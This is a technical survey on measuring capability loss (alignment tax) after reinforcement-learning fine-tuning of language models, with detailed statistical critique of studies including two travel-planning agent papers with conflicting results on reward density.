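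*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this range matters. The researchers used GRPO to fine-tune three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems for one pass, with a binary reward. The researchers then tested all three on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

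The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in its own domain and lost 1.8 points outside it, where it improved on code but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. The code model also got worse at those questions. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics, stayed about level on code and got worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between tasks with similar reasoning patterns. To support this, they had a language model label the steps in sample solutions, and the mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in code than to the mix in knowledge-intensive work. Similarity doesn't easily explain why training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics but not with other knowledge questions.

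The individual scores vary even more. The mathematics model's score fell from 52.0% to 44.7% on FinBench, a finance test, but barely moved on LegalBench and rose slightly on PubMedQA, a medical test. Testing only on FinBench would have shown a tax of about seven points, while testing only on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, would have shown a gain of nearly three.

A test also needs room to fall. The 1.5B model scored 0% on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, before RL, so no amount of damage could have shown up there. On a multiple-choice test with $k$ options, the floor is the score from guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, an accuracy of $a$ means that it knows a fraction

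$$\frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}$$

of the answers. At 40% accuracy with four options, the model knows only 20% of them, and that is the most it can forget. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) calculates this headroom for each benchmark from the untrained model's scores, with 95% intervals. A developer can do the same before training and drop the tests that could not register a loss.

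Low OOD scores can reflect forgetting or a failure to transfer. Forgetting means that the model scores below its starting point. Failure to transfer means that the in-domain gain brought no gain elsewhere, which leaves the model no worse than the starting checkpoint. Hu and colleagues often report the gap between in-domain and OOD gains, which mixes the two. In their mathematics training, the gap was 4.9 points for the 1.5B model and 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But only the 1.5B model showed an alignment tax, losing 1.8 points outside mathematics, while the Llama model gained 1.4.

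### Grading format and content separately

A model's score can fall because it answers in a form the checker cannot parse. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with the models they were built from. On TabFact, where the model judges whether a table supports a statement, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 64.2%, while Skywork-o1-Open, an RL-trained version of it, scored 7.1%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a loss of knowledge cannot explain the result. Most of Skywork-o1-Open's answers were probably missing or impossible for the checker to parse.

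Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found similar failures by reading individual outputs. Some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number from the options instead of the requested letter, and others put the answer inside Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct appeared to have forgotten a lot across many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

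A developer can split the score into two factors:

$$O = f \times c$$

Here $f$ is the share of outputs that the checker can read and $c$ is the accuracy among those. Suppose a score falls from 42% to 37%. If $f$ went from 0.95 to 0.84 while $c$ stayed at 0.44, the whole fall came from format. This split can mislead if the readable answers come from easier questions, so the developer should also regrade the unreadable outputs with a more forgiving method, such as a second model that extracts the intended answer. Both scores matter, because a correct answer in the wrong format is as bad as a wrong answer for a user whose software expects a certain format, but fixing the format may be much easier than restoring lost knowledge.

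The 18 comparisons also show how baselines and grading affect a headline figure. On average, the RL-trained models scored 2.9 points higher than their base models in-domain and 3.2 points lower on OOD tests. The in-domain gain depends on two code-trained models whose base models hardly functioned in this evaluation. One of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, against 76.8% after RL. The increase surely came more from its answers becoming gradeable than from new programming skill. Without those two models, the average change is −0.2 points in-domain and −3.7 points on OOD tests.

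The sign of the OOD average is better supported, since 12 of the 18 models scored lower outside their training domains. But the models differ in training data, algorithm and reward, so we cannot separate the effects of these factors using their results. For example, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME was trained with per-step rewards and gained 11.6 points in-domain but lost 3.7 elsewhere. Without a sparse-reward run from the same checkpoint, we cannot tell whether the per-step rewards contributed to the drop.

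### Comparing rewards at equal gains

Two rewards can teach the same task at different speeds. After 200 steps, a run with a partial-credit reward may have learned a lot while a run with a pass/fail reward has hardly changed, because most of its groups contained no success. Comparing their out-of-distribution scores at that point would partly measure how much each run had learned.

One correction is to divide the tax by the in-domain gain:

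$$\text{tax per point gained} = \frac{T_R}{G_R}$$

Hu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps while training their 1.5B model on mathematics for two passes through the data, which makes it possible to follow this ratio:

| Training steps | In-domain gain | OOD change | Tax per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 0.31 |

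The second half of training added more than half a point to the tax and only about 0.2 points to the gain. The in-domain score varied by more than 0.2 points between checkpoints, so the exact trade-off in the later steps is uncertain. Still, a developer who saw only the final model would not have known that an earlier checkpoint had most of the gain with a smaller loss.

A single ratio is therefore a poor summary of a run. It is better to plot the OOD score against the in-domain gain for every checkpoint, with one curve for each reward. If $O_R(g)$ is the OOD score when a run with reward $R$ has gained $g$ points in-domain, the cost of density at that gain is

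$$C(g) = O_{\text{sparse}}(g) - O_{\text{dense}}(g)$$

When the curves coincide, the dense reward causes no extra damage for the same amount of learning, even if its final model has a larger tax because it learned more. The comparison works only for gains that both runs reach. Beyond that range, the developer has to decide whether the extra in-domain performance is worth the loss outside the training task.

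Ratios also behave badly when the denominator is small, as a widely used measure of transfer shows. In Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, the researchers define a Transferability Index. For each group $g$ of benchmarks, they average the relative gains over the base model, then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\left(\frac{y_b}{x_b} - 1\right), \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

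Here $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in the group, and $x_b$ and $y_b$ are the scores of the base model and the trained model on benchmark $b$. The index is positive when the gain in mathematics came with a gain elsewhere, and negative when it came with a loss.

Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 existing reasoning models this way and then ran a controlled study. They trained the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They also trained two copies with SFT on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems, one on solutions generated with that model's long "thinking" mode on and one on solutions generated with it off.

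| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Index, other reasoning | Index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | | |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | +79.6 | +29.3 |
| SFT, thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | +68.6 | −41.2 |
| SFT, no thinking | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 | +741.5 | −250.2 |

(The first three columns are averages over four benchmarks each, calculated from the individual scores.)

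RL on mathematics improved scores in all three groups, whereas both SFT models got much worse at non-reasoning tasks such as answering questions about a passage. But the index exaggerates some differences and reverses others. The no-thinking model has by far the highest index for other reasoning, although it got worse on two of the four benchmarks. Its index is inflated because its score on a third, a planning test, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of nearly 550%, and because the index divides by the mathematics gain, which was small. The no-thinking model also has a much worse non-reasoning index than the thinking model (−250 against −41), even though it lost fewer points. Plotting raw scores is a safer way to compare two rewards than using this index.

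The contrast between RL and SFT also needs some caution, because the SFT learning rate was fifty times the RL learning rate. Format probably contributed too. The thinking model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, far below what guessing would score, since the task is a two-way choice between factual and hallucinated content.

Different starting points may explain much of the apparent contradiction between the successful transfer from mathematics and Hu and colleagues' results. Huan and colleagues began with a pretrained model that scored only 10% on one conversational question-answering test, so learning to give any usable answer could raise its scores. Hu and colleagues' 1.5B model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples and had less to gain in this way. The model sizes and the tests also differed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

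### Looking at individual problems

An unchanged average can hide large losses. If a model forgets the answers to 60 questions out of 500 and learns the answers to 60 others, its score stays the same, but a user who relied on the first 60 has lost something. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare each question before and after training. They call the share of questions that went from right to wrong forgetting, $F$, and the share that went from wrong to right backward transfer, $B$. The tax is the difference between them:

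$$T = F - B$$

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that $F$ cannot be calculated from the two accuracies alone. A developer has to save the result for every question.

Guessing adds false changes in both directions. On a test with $k$ options and accuracies of $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as

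$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

The first factor is the share of questions answered correctly by luck before training, and the second is the overall error rate afterwards. With four options and 70% accuracy before and after training, the formula gives 3%. That is probably too low, because lucky guesses come from questions the model doesn't know. If it is still guessing at those questions after training, it will get 75% of them wrong instead of 30%, which gives 7.5%. A more direct check is to sample answers from the starting checkpoint twice and count how many change from right to wrong with no training.

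Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed individual problems during training. They call a problem mastered when every sampled rollout solves it. If $M_t$ is the set of problems mastered at step $t$, the share retained $\Delta$ steps later is

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

Correct-set turnover is the continual movement of problems into and out of the set that a model currently answers correctly. A related measure counts the validation problems that the model solved earlier but now gets wrong. In an ordinary GRPO run on image-and-text reasoning, accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps while this count kept rising. The model was still solving new problems, but losses on others increasingly cancelled out those gains.

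GRPO makes such losses possible because a group of rollouts gives no reward signal when all of them succeed or all fail, while updates from other problems continue to change the model. ReMind, Qin and colleagues' remedy, queues some mastered problems for review. Every five steps, queued problems replace 10% of the batch, or about 2% of all training prompts, and the model attempts them again. A problem leaves the queue if every attempt succeeds and returns to the back if any fails. A mix of successes and failures also gives the model a reward signal to learn from.

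ReMind reduced the number of lost problems from about 190 to about 155, while the number the model had ever solved was close to 500 in both runs. It also raised the average over eight benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems with the same budget raised it to 62.92, so a large part of the improvement came from reviewing earlier problems at all.

Some of these counts overstate forgetting. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of solving a problem and makes one sampled attempt at each of ten checkpoints. It will almost certainly solve the problem at least once, and it will fail at the last checkpoint half the time. When it does, the problem counts as lost, although the model's chance of solving it has not changed. Similarly, 269 of the 1,275 reviews of mastered problems (21%) included at least one failure, but a model with a constant success rate of 97% would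 fail at least once in eight attempts 22% of the time.

Comparisons in which such noise affects both sides provide better evidence. When Qin and colleagues reviewed the same mastered problems immediately or after a delay, retention was lower after the delay, and the gap grew as the delay increased from 5 to 40 steps. They also had the model attempt each of 292 validation problems 64 times, using problems that the base model solved sometimes, but no more than half the time. After ordinary GRPO, the model had completely lost the ability to solve 11.0% of these problems, compared with 6.8% with ReMind.

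Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, use success rates instead of a strict mastered-or-not label. For each problem $q$, let $m(q,t)$ be the model's success rate at checkpoint $t$ and $m^*(q,t)$ the best rate it has reached so far. Averaging over problems, they define

$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)\big], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)\big]$$

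The attained gain minus the unrecovered loss equals the ordinary change in average score. In one GRPO run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, for a net gain of 10.7 points. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each problem favours scores that are high by chance, which inflates both quantities, so the method needs many attempts per problem.

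Both studies measured forgetting on problems like those in training, and neither varied reward density. But their methods apply directly to out-of-distribution tests. For instance, measuring unrecovered loss on search questions would show whether an agent trained on travel tasks first improved at search and then lost the improvement, which comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss.

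### Intervals and repeated runs

Saving the result for each question also gives a narrower interval for the tax. For $N$ independent questions, each answered once before and once after training, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(T) = \sqrt{\frac{F + B - (F-B)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on the same 500 questions before and after fine-tuning. It goes from right to wrong on 12% of them and from wrong to right on 7%. The tax is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±3.8. If accuracy fell from 42% to 37%, treating the two scores as independent samples would widen the interval to about ±6.1. If the benchmarks differ greatly in size, the developer should report each one separately, because the largest benchmark would dominate a pooled result.

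This interval covers only the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. Training is also random, so a second run with the same reward can end with a different tax. Hu and colleagues' significance test treats the benchmark problems as the source of uncertainty, so it doesn't account for variation between runs. After one pass through the data, their main mathematics run had a gain of 3.1 points and a tax of 1.8. At the same stage in their checkpoint series, the model had gained 4.5 points and lost 0.9. The two taxes differ by 0.9 points, which is as large as the smaller tax, and the difference could have come from training or evaluation.

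Each reward therefore needs several runs, with the tax calculated for each run before averaging. If the tax has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, three runs give a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points and five give about ±1.9, so three would be too few to establish a two-point difference between rewards. Both sides of the comparison need repeated runs. Qin and colleagues repeated ReMind with three more random seeds and got averages within 0.06 points of each other, but they give only one result for ordinary GRPO, so the uncertainty in the improvement is unknown.

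Averaging over runs can hide damage. If each of three runs loses nine points on a different one of three tests and nothing on the other two, the average loss on every test is only three points, although each model has lost nine points on one test. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* accounts for this by averaging the worst result from each run, and keeps that figure separate from the worst of the average results.

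The developer must also avoid choosing a checkpoint by its OOD score, because the highest score will be partly due to luck. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives an error bound for OOD scores that shrinks with the square root of the number of test problems, so halving the bound takes four times as many problems. The bound holds only if the choice of model did not depend on those problems. Selecting checkpoints by their in-domain gain meets that condition. A developer who wants to stop training when OOD performance starts to fall needs two sets of OOD problems, one to decide when to stop and another to measure the tax.

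## Two travel-planning studies with opposite answers

Two teams trained agents on the same travel benchmark with nearly the same set of rewards and drew opposite conclusions about how this affected performance outside the training task. Wu and colleagues report that their most detailed reward caused a severe alignment tax in a 7B model, while Zhu and colleagues report that their agents mostly kept or improved their scores on other tasks. Their data conflict less than their conclusions, because the teams began RL from different kinds of model and tested different skills, and only Wu's team published out-of-distribution scores for each reward.

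### The benchmark

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 1,225 travel requests, of which 1,000 form the test set. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for no more than $1,400. Longer trips last five or seven days and cover two or three cities. The agent has six tools for searching a frozen database of nearly four million flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, and it must return a complete day-by-day plan.

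A program checks each plan against eight commonsense rules, which the user does not state. For example, everything in the plan must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and the stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. The program also checks the user's own requirements, called hard constraints. An easy request has only a budget. A medium request adds one requirement about food or rooms, and a hard request adds three, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

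Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking 12 minutes on average. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of the human plan, which ruled out many costlier plans. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 0.6% of the test requests in 2024. A year later, Zhu and colleagues measured 21.2% for GPT-5.

Both teams built their rewards from the benchmark's scores. The micro score is the share of rules a plan satisfies in a category, and the macro score is 1 if the plan satisfies all of them. A plan counts as a success if it satisfies every rule in both categories.

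### Four rewards and three model sizes

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on their 1,198 example transcripts, then ran GRPO on 1,000 new synthetic requests, changing only the reward between runs. Each run made five passes through the requests with eight rollouts per request on each pass, or about 40,000 rollouts in 155 updates.

They describe SUM as the total of all the sub-metrics. Written out with equal weights, as in the densest reward of Zhu and colleagues, it is

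$$r_{\text{SUM}} = s^{\text{micro}}_{\text{cs}} + s^{\text{micro}}_{\text{hard}} + s^{\text{macro}}_{\text{cs}} + s^{\text{macro}}_{\text{hard}} + s^{\text{success}}$$

where "cs" stands for the commonsense rules and "hard" for the hard constraints. Two sparser rewards drop some of these terms:

$$r_{\text{MACRO}} = s^{\text{macro}}_{\text{cs}} + s^{\text{macro}}_{\text{hard}} + s^{\text{success}}, \qquad r_{\text{SUCCESS}} = s^{\text{success}}$$

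The fourth reward, CURRICULUM, uses SUM for the first two passes, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

SUM is coarser than it looks on easy requests, which made up 40% of the training set. The budget is the only hard constraint in these requests, so the micro and macro scores for hard constraints are equal, and staying within budget adds two of the five points at once. Satisfying one more commonsense rule usually adds an eighth of a point.

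MACRO can only be 0, 1 for completing one category, or 3 for full success, but it still gives a weak model much more to learn from than SUCCESS does. The 7B SFT checkpoint satisfied every commonsense rule in 33.1% of its test plans, every hard constraint in 31.3%, and both in 19.7%, so 44.7% of its plans (33.1 + 31.3 − 19.7) would have scored above zero under MACRO. If rollouts were independent and equally likely to succeed, all eight rollouts in a group would score zero in 17% of groups under SUCCESS and in under 1% under MACRO. A developer can therefore eliminate most all-zero groups without rewarding individual rules.

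In the out-of-distribution tests, the agents answered questions from seven collections using only a Wikipedia search tool. The table shows the percentage success rate on the 1,000 travel test requests and the average percentage score across the seven collections.

| | 1.5B travel | 1.5B search | 3B travel | 3B search | 7B travel | 7B search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
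| SFT checkpoint | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

Every reward greatly improved travel planning, and the differences between rewards were small by comparison. Wu and colleagues conclude that a purely sparse reward is suboptimal because SUCCESS never came first. But it came second at 1.5B and 7B, within two points of the best both times. The 1.5B model learned slightly more from SUCCESS than from SUM, even though it started with a success rate of only 6.9%. At least on this task, partial credit after SFT was much less necessary than the expected number of empty groups would suggest.

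At 1.5B and 3B, the agent did at least as well on search questions as its SFT checkpoint, whichever reward was used. The 1.5B checkpoint scored only 11.5%, so its score had little room to fall. A low starting score does not explain the 3B result, because that checkpoint scored 30.7%.

Only the 7B agents show an alignment tax. Their scores fell by 5.2 points under SUM, 3.2 under SUCCESS and 0.8 under CURRICULUM, but rose by a point under MACRO.

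### Does the loss grow with density?

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to overly dense, task-specific rewards, which they think make the model overfit to TravelPlanner's format. If density were the cause, the loss should grow from SUCCESS, the sparsest possible reward, to MACRO to SUM. At 7B, however, the model lost 3.2 points with SUCCESS, gained 1.0 with MACRO, and lost 5.2 with SUM.

Results at the other model sizes don't support the explanation either. Going from the sparsest reward, SUCCESS, to the densest, SUM, had no consistent effect on the search score. The score rose by 2.5 points at 1.5B, stayed the same at 3B and fell by 2.0 points at 7B.

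MACRO is more consistent. It beat SUM on search questions by 1.3, 2.6 and 6.2 points as the models got larger, and it beat SUCCESS by 3.8, 2.6 and 4.2. If the three rewards were equally good, one of them would still come first at all three sizes by chance one time in nine, so this result is only suggestive. It fits the idea that rewarding individual rules harms other abilities, but then the poor result under SUCCESS, which doesn't reward individual rules, needs a separate explanation.

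CURRICULUM's results are the hardest to explain. It had the lowest search score of the four at 1.5B, the highest at 3B and the second highest at 7B. Either the effect of a staged reward depends strongly on model size, or single runs vary a lot.

Another possibility is that the agents that improved most at travel planning lost the most on other tasks, whatever their reward. At 7B the two best planners, trained with SUM and SUCCESS, were the two worst at search, and at 1.5B the best planner was also the worst at search. At 3B the pattern reverses: CURRICULUM was best at both planning and search, and SUCCESS was worst or tied for worst. Comparing the rewards at equal travel gains would help, but that requires OOD scores from several checkpoints in each run. Wu and colleagues tested only the checkpoint from each run that scored best on 180 validation requests, which may have come earlier in training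 for some rewards than for others.

### Where the 7B agent lost points

The loss is very uneven across the seven tests, which the average doesn't show. This table shows the change from the 7B SFT checkpoint on each test, in percentage points.

| Search test | SFT score | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.2 | −5.7 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| TriviaQA | 59.7 | −5.2 | +1.5 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
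| PopQA | 37.6 | −2.8 | +2.0 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| HotpotQA | 47.0 | −2.2 | +1.8 | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.8 | −3.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| MuSiQue | 16.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Bamboogle | 53.6 | −16.0 | −0.8 | −12.0 | −8.0 |

Under SUM, 16 of the 36 points lost across the seven tests come from Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require combining two facts. All its scores in this comparison are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests that it has 125 questions and that the 16-point fall amounts to 20 of them. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the average gives Bamboogle the same weight as much larger tests.

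Without Bamboogle, the tax shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.3 under SUM and from 3.2 to 1.7 under SUCCESS. The tax under CURRICULUM becomes a gain of 0.4, and MACRO's gain rises slightly to 1.3. The order of the rewards stays the same. SUM also lowered all seven scores, so the loss does not depend on one unusual test. However, the seven tests all measured the same trained model, so they are not independent confirmations.

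Under SUM, scores fell by an average of 4.6 points on the simpler factual questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, but by only 2.1 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which also need several steps. The losses therefore do not suggest that the agent mainly forgot how to combine facts.

### Lost format or lost ability

Wu and colleagues count a search question as failed if the agent gives a wrong answer, leaves out the tags that should surround its answer, runs past the context limit or makes more than 60 tool calls. They do not report these failures separately, so readers cannot tell directly from the scores whether the SUM agent became worse at finding information or only worse at presenting it.

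Under SUM, six of the scores fell by between 5% and 14% of their starting value, and Bamboogle fell by 30%. This is indirect evidence that the agent had not simply begun to leave out the tags at a fixed rate, which would have lowered every score by the same proportion. A formatting fault that appears more often on some kinds of question could still produce this pattern.

The two tasks also share most of their format. In both, the agent writes out its reasoning, makes one tool call at a time and puts its final answer between the same tags. More practice with this format in travel planning should help with search questions, and at 1.5B it probably did. But the travel answers in the SFT transcripts are itineraries of about 1,200 tokens, while a search answer should be a few words. An agent with a stronger habit of writing itineraries might surround a correct search answer with unnecessary text,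 and an exact-match scorer would then reject it.

The search prompt could have made this worse because it included an instruction to wrap "the final itinerary" in answer tags, a phrase evidently left over from the travel prompt. All the agents received the same wording, so the test was fair in that respect, but an agent trained longer or harder on itineraries might react to the word "itinerary" more strongly than its SFT checkpoint did.

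Tool-using agents can lose the correct output format without losing the ability to use tools. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* describes agents that kept this underlying ability but abruptly stopped producing usable tool calls because the probability of certain control tokens spiked. The 7B travel agent's loss is much milder, and nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

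Wu and colleagues gave badly formatted rollouts a score of zero under all four rewards, including MACRO, which caused no loss. The format rule therefore cannot by itself explain why the rewards had different effects. Overfitting to format could still explain the difference, but only if the rule interacted with the behavior each reward encourages.

### More requests, harder requests

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues is also relevant to the tax, though it varies the amount of training data rather than the reward. They trained the 3B model with CURRICULUM on between 100 and 2,000 requests, keeping the number of updates at about 155. Increasing the requests from 1,000 to 2,000 raised travel success from 49.9% to 50.8% but lowered the search average from 35.0% to 32.2%. They conclude that too much data makes the model over-optimise for travel planning.

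The evidence for this is weak. The search averages were 33.8%, 33.4% and 33.6% with 100, 200 and 500 requests, so they show no steady trend, only a high score at 1,000 and a low one at 2,000. All five runs beat the SFT checkpoint's 30.7%. The explanation is also odd, because the run with 2,000 requests had no more updates than the others and used each request half as often as the run with 1,000, which would normally reduce overfitting.

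The reward schedule might have contributed. CURRICULUM normally changes the reward after the second and fourth passes through the data, but 155 updates on 2,000 requests amount to only two and a half passes. Unless the researchers rescaled the schedule, which they may well have done, that run would have spent about 80% of its updates on SUM and never reached SUCCESS. The experiment would then have changed the density of the reward along with the amount of data.

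They also compared sets of 1,000 requests of different difficulty. The agent trained only on hard requests succeeded on 25.9% of travel tasks, against 49.9% for the mixed set, but its search average was 34.0%, just a point lower than the mixed set's. The improvement in search at 3B seems to depend little on how well the agent learned to satisfy travel constraints. It probably comes from more general skills that the agent practices even when its travel plans fail, such as making valid tool calls and finishing with an answer.

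### The recommended reward

Wu and colleagues still recommend SUM for the 7B model because it gave the highest travel score. The model card for *Agent-STAR-RL-7B*, the version they released on Hugging Face, lists SUM as the reward, so anyone who downloads it for general use gets the version with the largest measured alignment tax.

The SUM agent scored 3.9 points higher than the MACRO agent on travel success and 6.2 points lower on search questions. The gain is less certain than the loss, because with 1,000 test requests, the choice of requests alone gives the difference in travel success a margin of error of about ±4 points. Changing the algorithm had an effect of similar size. Replacing GRPO with DAPO, a variant that drops groups whose rewards are all equal, lowered the SUM agent's travel success from 62.8% to 58.4%. For the 1.5B model trained with MACRO, the same replacement raised travel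 success from 30.1% to 36.9%, a larger change than the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards.

SUM is a defensible choice for an agent that will only plan trips. If the agent will also have to look things up, these results favour MACRO, though each figure comes from one run.

### Planner-R1: the same rewards without SFT

Zhu and colleagues trained their agents, called Planner-R1, from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They ran RL directly on the released models, with no SFT stage of their own. Their 180 training requests came from the benchmark's official training and validation sets. In the main comparison, each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 requests per step and eight rollouts per request, so each request came up about 44 times. As in the other study, they used no KL penalty.

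Their Stages 1, 2 and 3 correspond to SUM, MACRO and SUCCESS, and they also tested a staged curriculum. They ran every combination five times, which makes it much easier to judge whether differences in their travel results are due to chance. The table shows average success on the test set with 95% intervals.

| Reward | 8B travel success | 32B travel success |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.0 | 0.6 |
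| SUM | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| MACRO | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| SUCCESS | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Staged | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

At 8B, whether the model learned at all depended on the density of the reward. Three of the five runs with MACRO collapsed, as did all five with SUCCESS. At 32B, the rewards gave similar results, with no statistically significant differences.

"Collapse" may be the wrong word for the SUCCESS runs, because the 8B model probably never started learning. Before tuning, it delivered no complete plan on the test set, so nearly every group in training would have contained eight zero rewards and produced no update. The untuned 32B model succeeded 0.6% of the time, so about one group in twenty would have contained a success, and a few hundred such groups over a run were evidently enough for it to learn. Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model is far smaller than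 the 8B model, but it reached 33.8% with SUCCESS because SFT had already taught it to succeed occasionally. Whether a developer needs partial credit seems to depend more on how often the model succeeds before RL than on its size.

The MACRO collapses look different. Across the five 8B runs, the agents delivered a plan 99.9% of the time and satisfied all the hard constraints in 48.6% of cases. They satisfied all the commonsense rules in 30.2% of cases on average, with an interval of ±51.9, which is almost exactly what two runs at about 75% and three near zero would give. So the three collapsed runs had apparently learned to earn the point for hard constraints while almost never earning the one for commonsense. When a model almost never satisfies all eight commonsense rules, MACRO gives it no signal about which ones it is breaking, whereas SUM would have rewarded each rule separately. The agents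 in the other study avoided this problem, presumably because their SFT checkpoints already completed both categories some of the time.

### Scores outside travel planning

Zhu and colleagues tested their agents on three other suites. Natural Plan has problems about planning trips, arranging meetings and scheduling calendars, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Multi-IF tests whether a model follows instructions over three turns of a conversation. In τ-bench, the agent handles retail customer requests by calling functions.

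| Model (RL steps) | Trip | Meeting | Calendar | Multi-IF turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B untuned | 12.9 | 82.0 | 22.7 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 9.5 |
| 8B (500) | 14.0 | 83.2 | 24.3 | 89.4 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| 8B (2,000) | 14.0 | 84.0 | 23.2 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 77.2 | 12.1 |
| 8B (3,000) | 10.7 | 84.5 | 20.1 | 89.8 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 15.1 |
| 32B untuned | 11.3 | 77.0 | 32.2 | 89.1 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 28.0 |
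| 32B (500) | 15.7 | 79.8 | 33.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 28.7 |
| 32B (2,000) | 19.5 | 80.2 | 34.4 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 33.9 |

Most scores stayed level or rose. After 2,000 steps, both models scored higher than their starting checkpoints on every measure. The 8B model then got worse between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, ending 2.2 points below its starting score on trip planning and 2.6 below on calendar scheduling. Neither loss would be visible from the average of its seven scores alone, which was still about a point higher than before RL.

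This table does not isolate the effect of reward density, because it has no separate rows for SUM, MACRO and SUCCESS. The researchers chose the densest reward for their longer runs, so the 2,000-step and 3,000-step agents evidently trained with SUM. Their results show that a dense partial-credit reward need not cause a general loss, even after very long training. A sparser reward might still have produced larger gains or avoided the two late losses.

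Zhu and colleagues attribute the stability to their output format. Their agents had to write each plan as JSON with a fixed structure to earn any reward. They argue that this ties meaning to format and strengthens the habit of relying on tool results. They did not train an agent without the JSON requirement, so the explanation is untested. Wu and colleagues let their agents write ordinary prose because they feared that strict JSON would interfere with reasoning, but they did not test that either.

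The late losses fit poorly with the JSON explanation. They occurred in the planning suite, which resembles the training task most closely and requires an exact match with the reference answer. If practice with a rigid format protected other abilities, these scores should have been among the least likely to fall. Hundreds of passes over the same JSON plans could just as well have made the model slightly worse at other answer formats, although its score on meeting planning, in the same suite, kept rising.

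### How far a single run can mislead

Planner-R1's intervals help us judge how much to trust the other study's single runs. With five runs, a 95% interval of ±$h$ corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of about $0.8h$. For travel success, that standard deviation is about 3.5 points for the 8B model under SUM, 6.4 for the 32B model under SUM and 11.4 for the 32B model under SUCCESS. In one 32B run, success fell from 44% to 26% and then rose to 51% as training continued, so the choice of checkpoint could have changed the result by 25 points.

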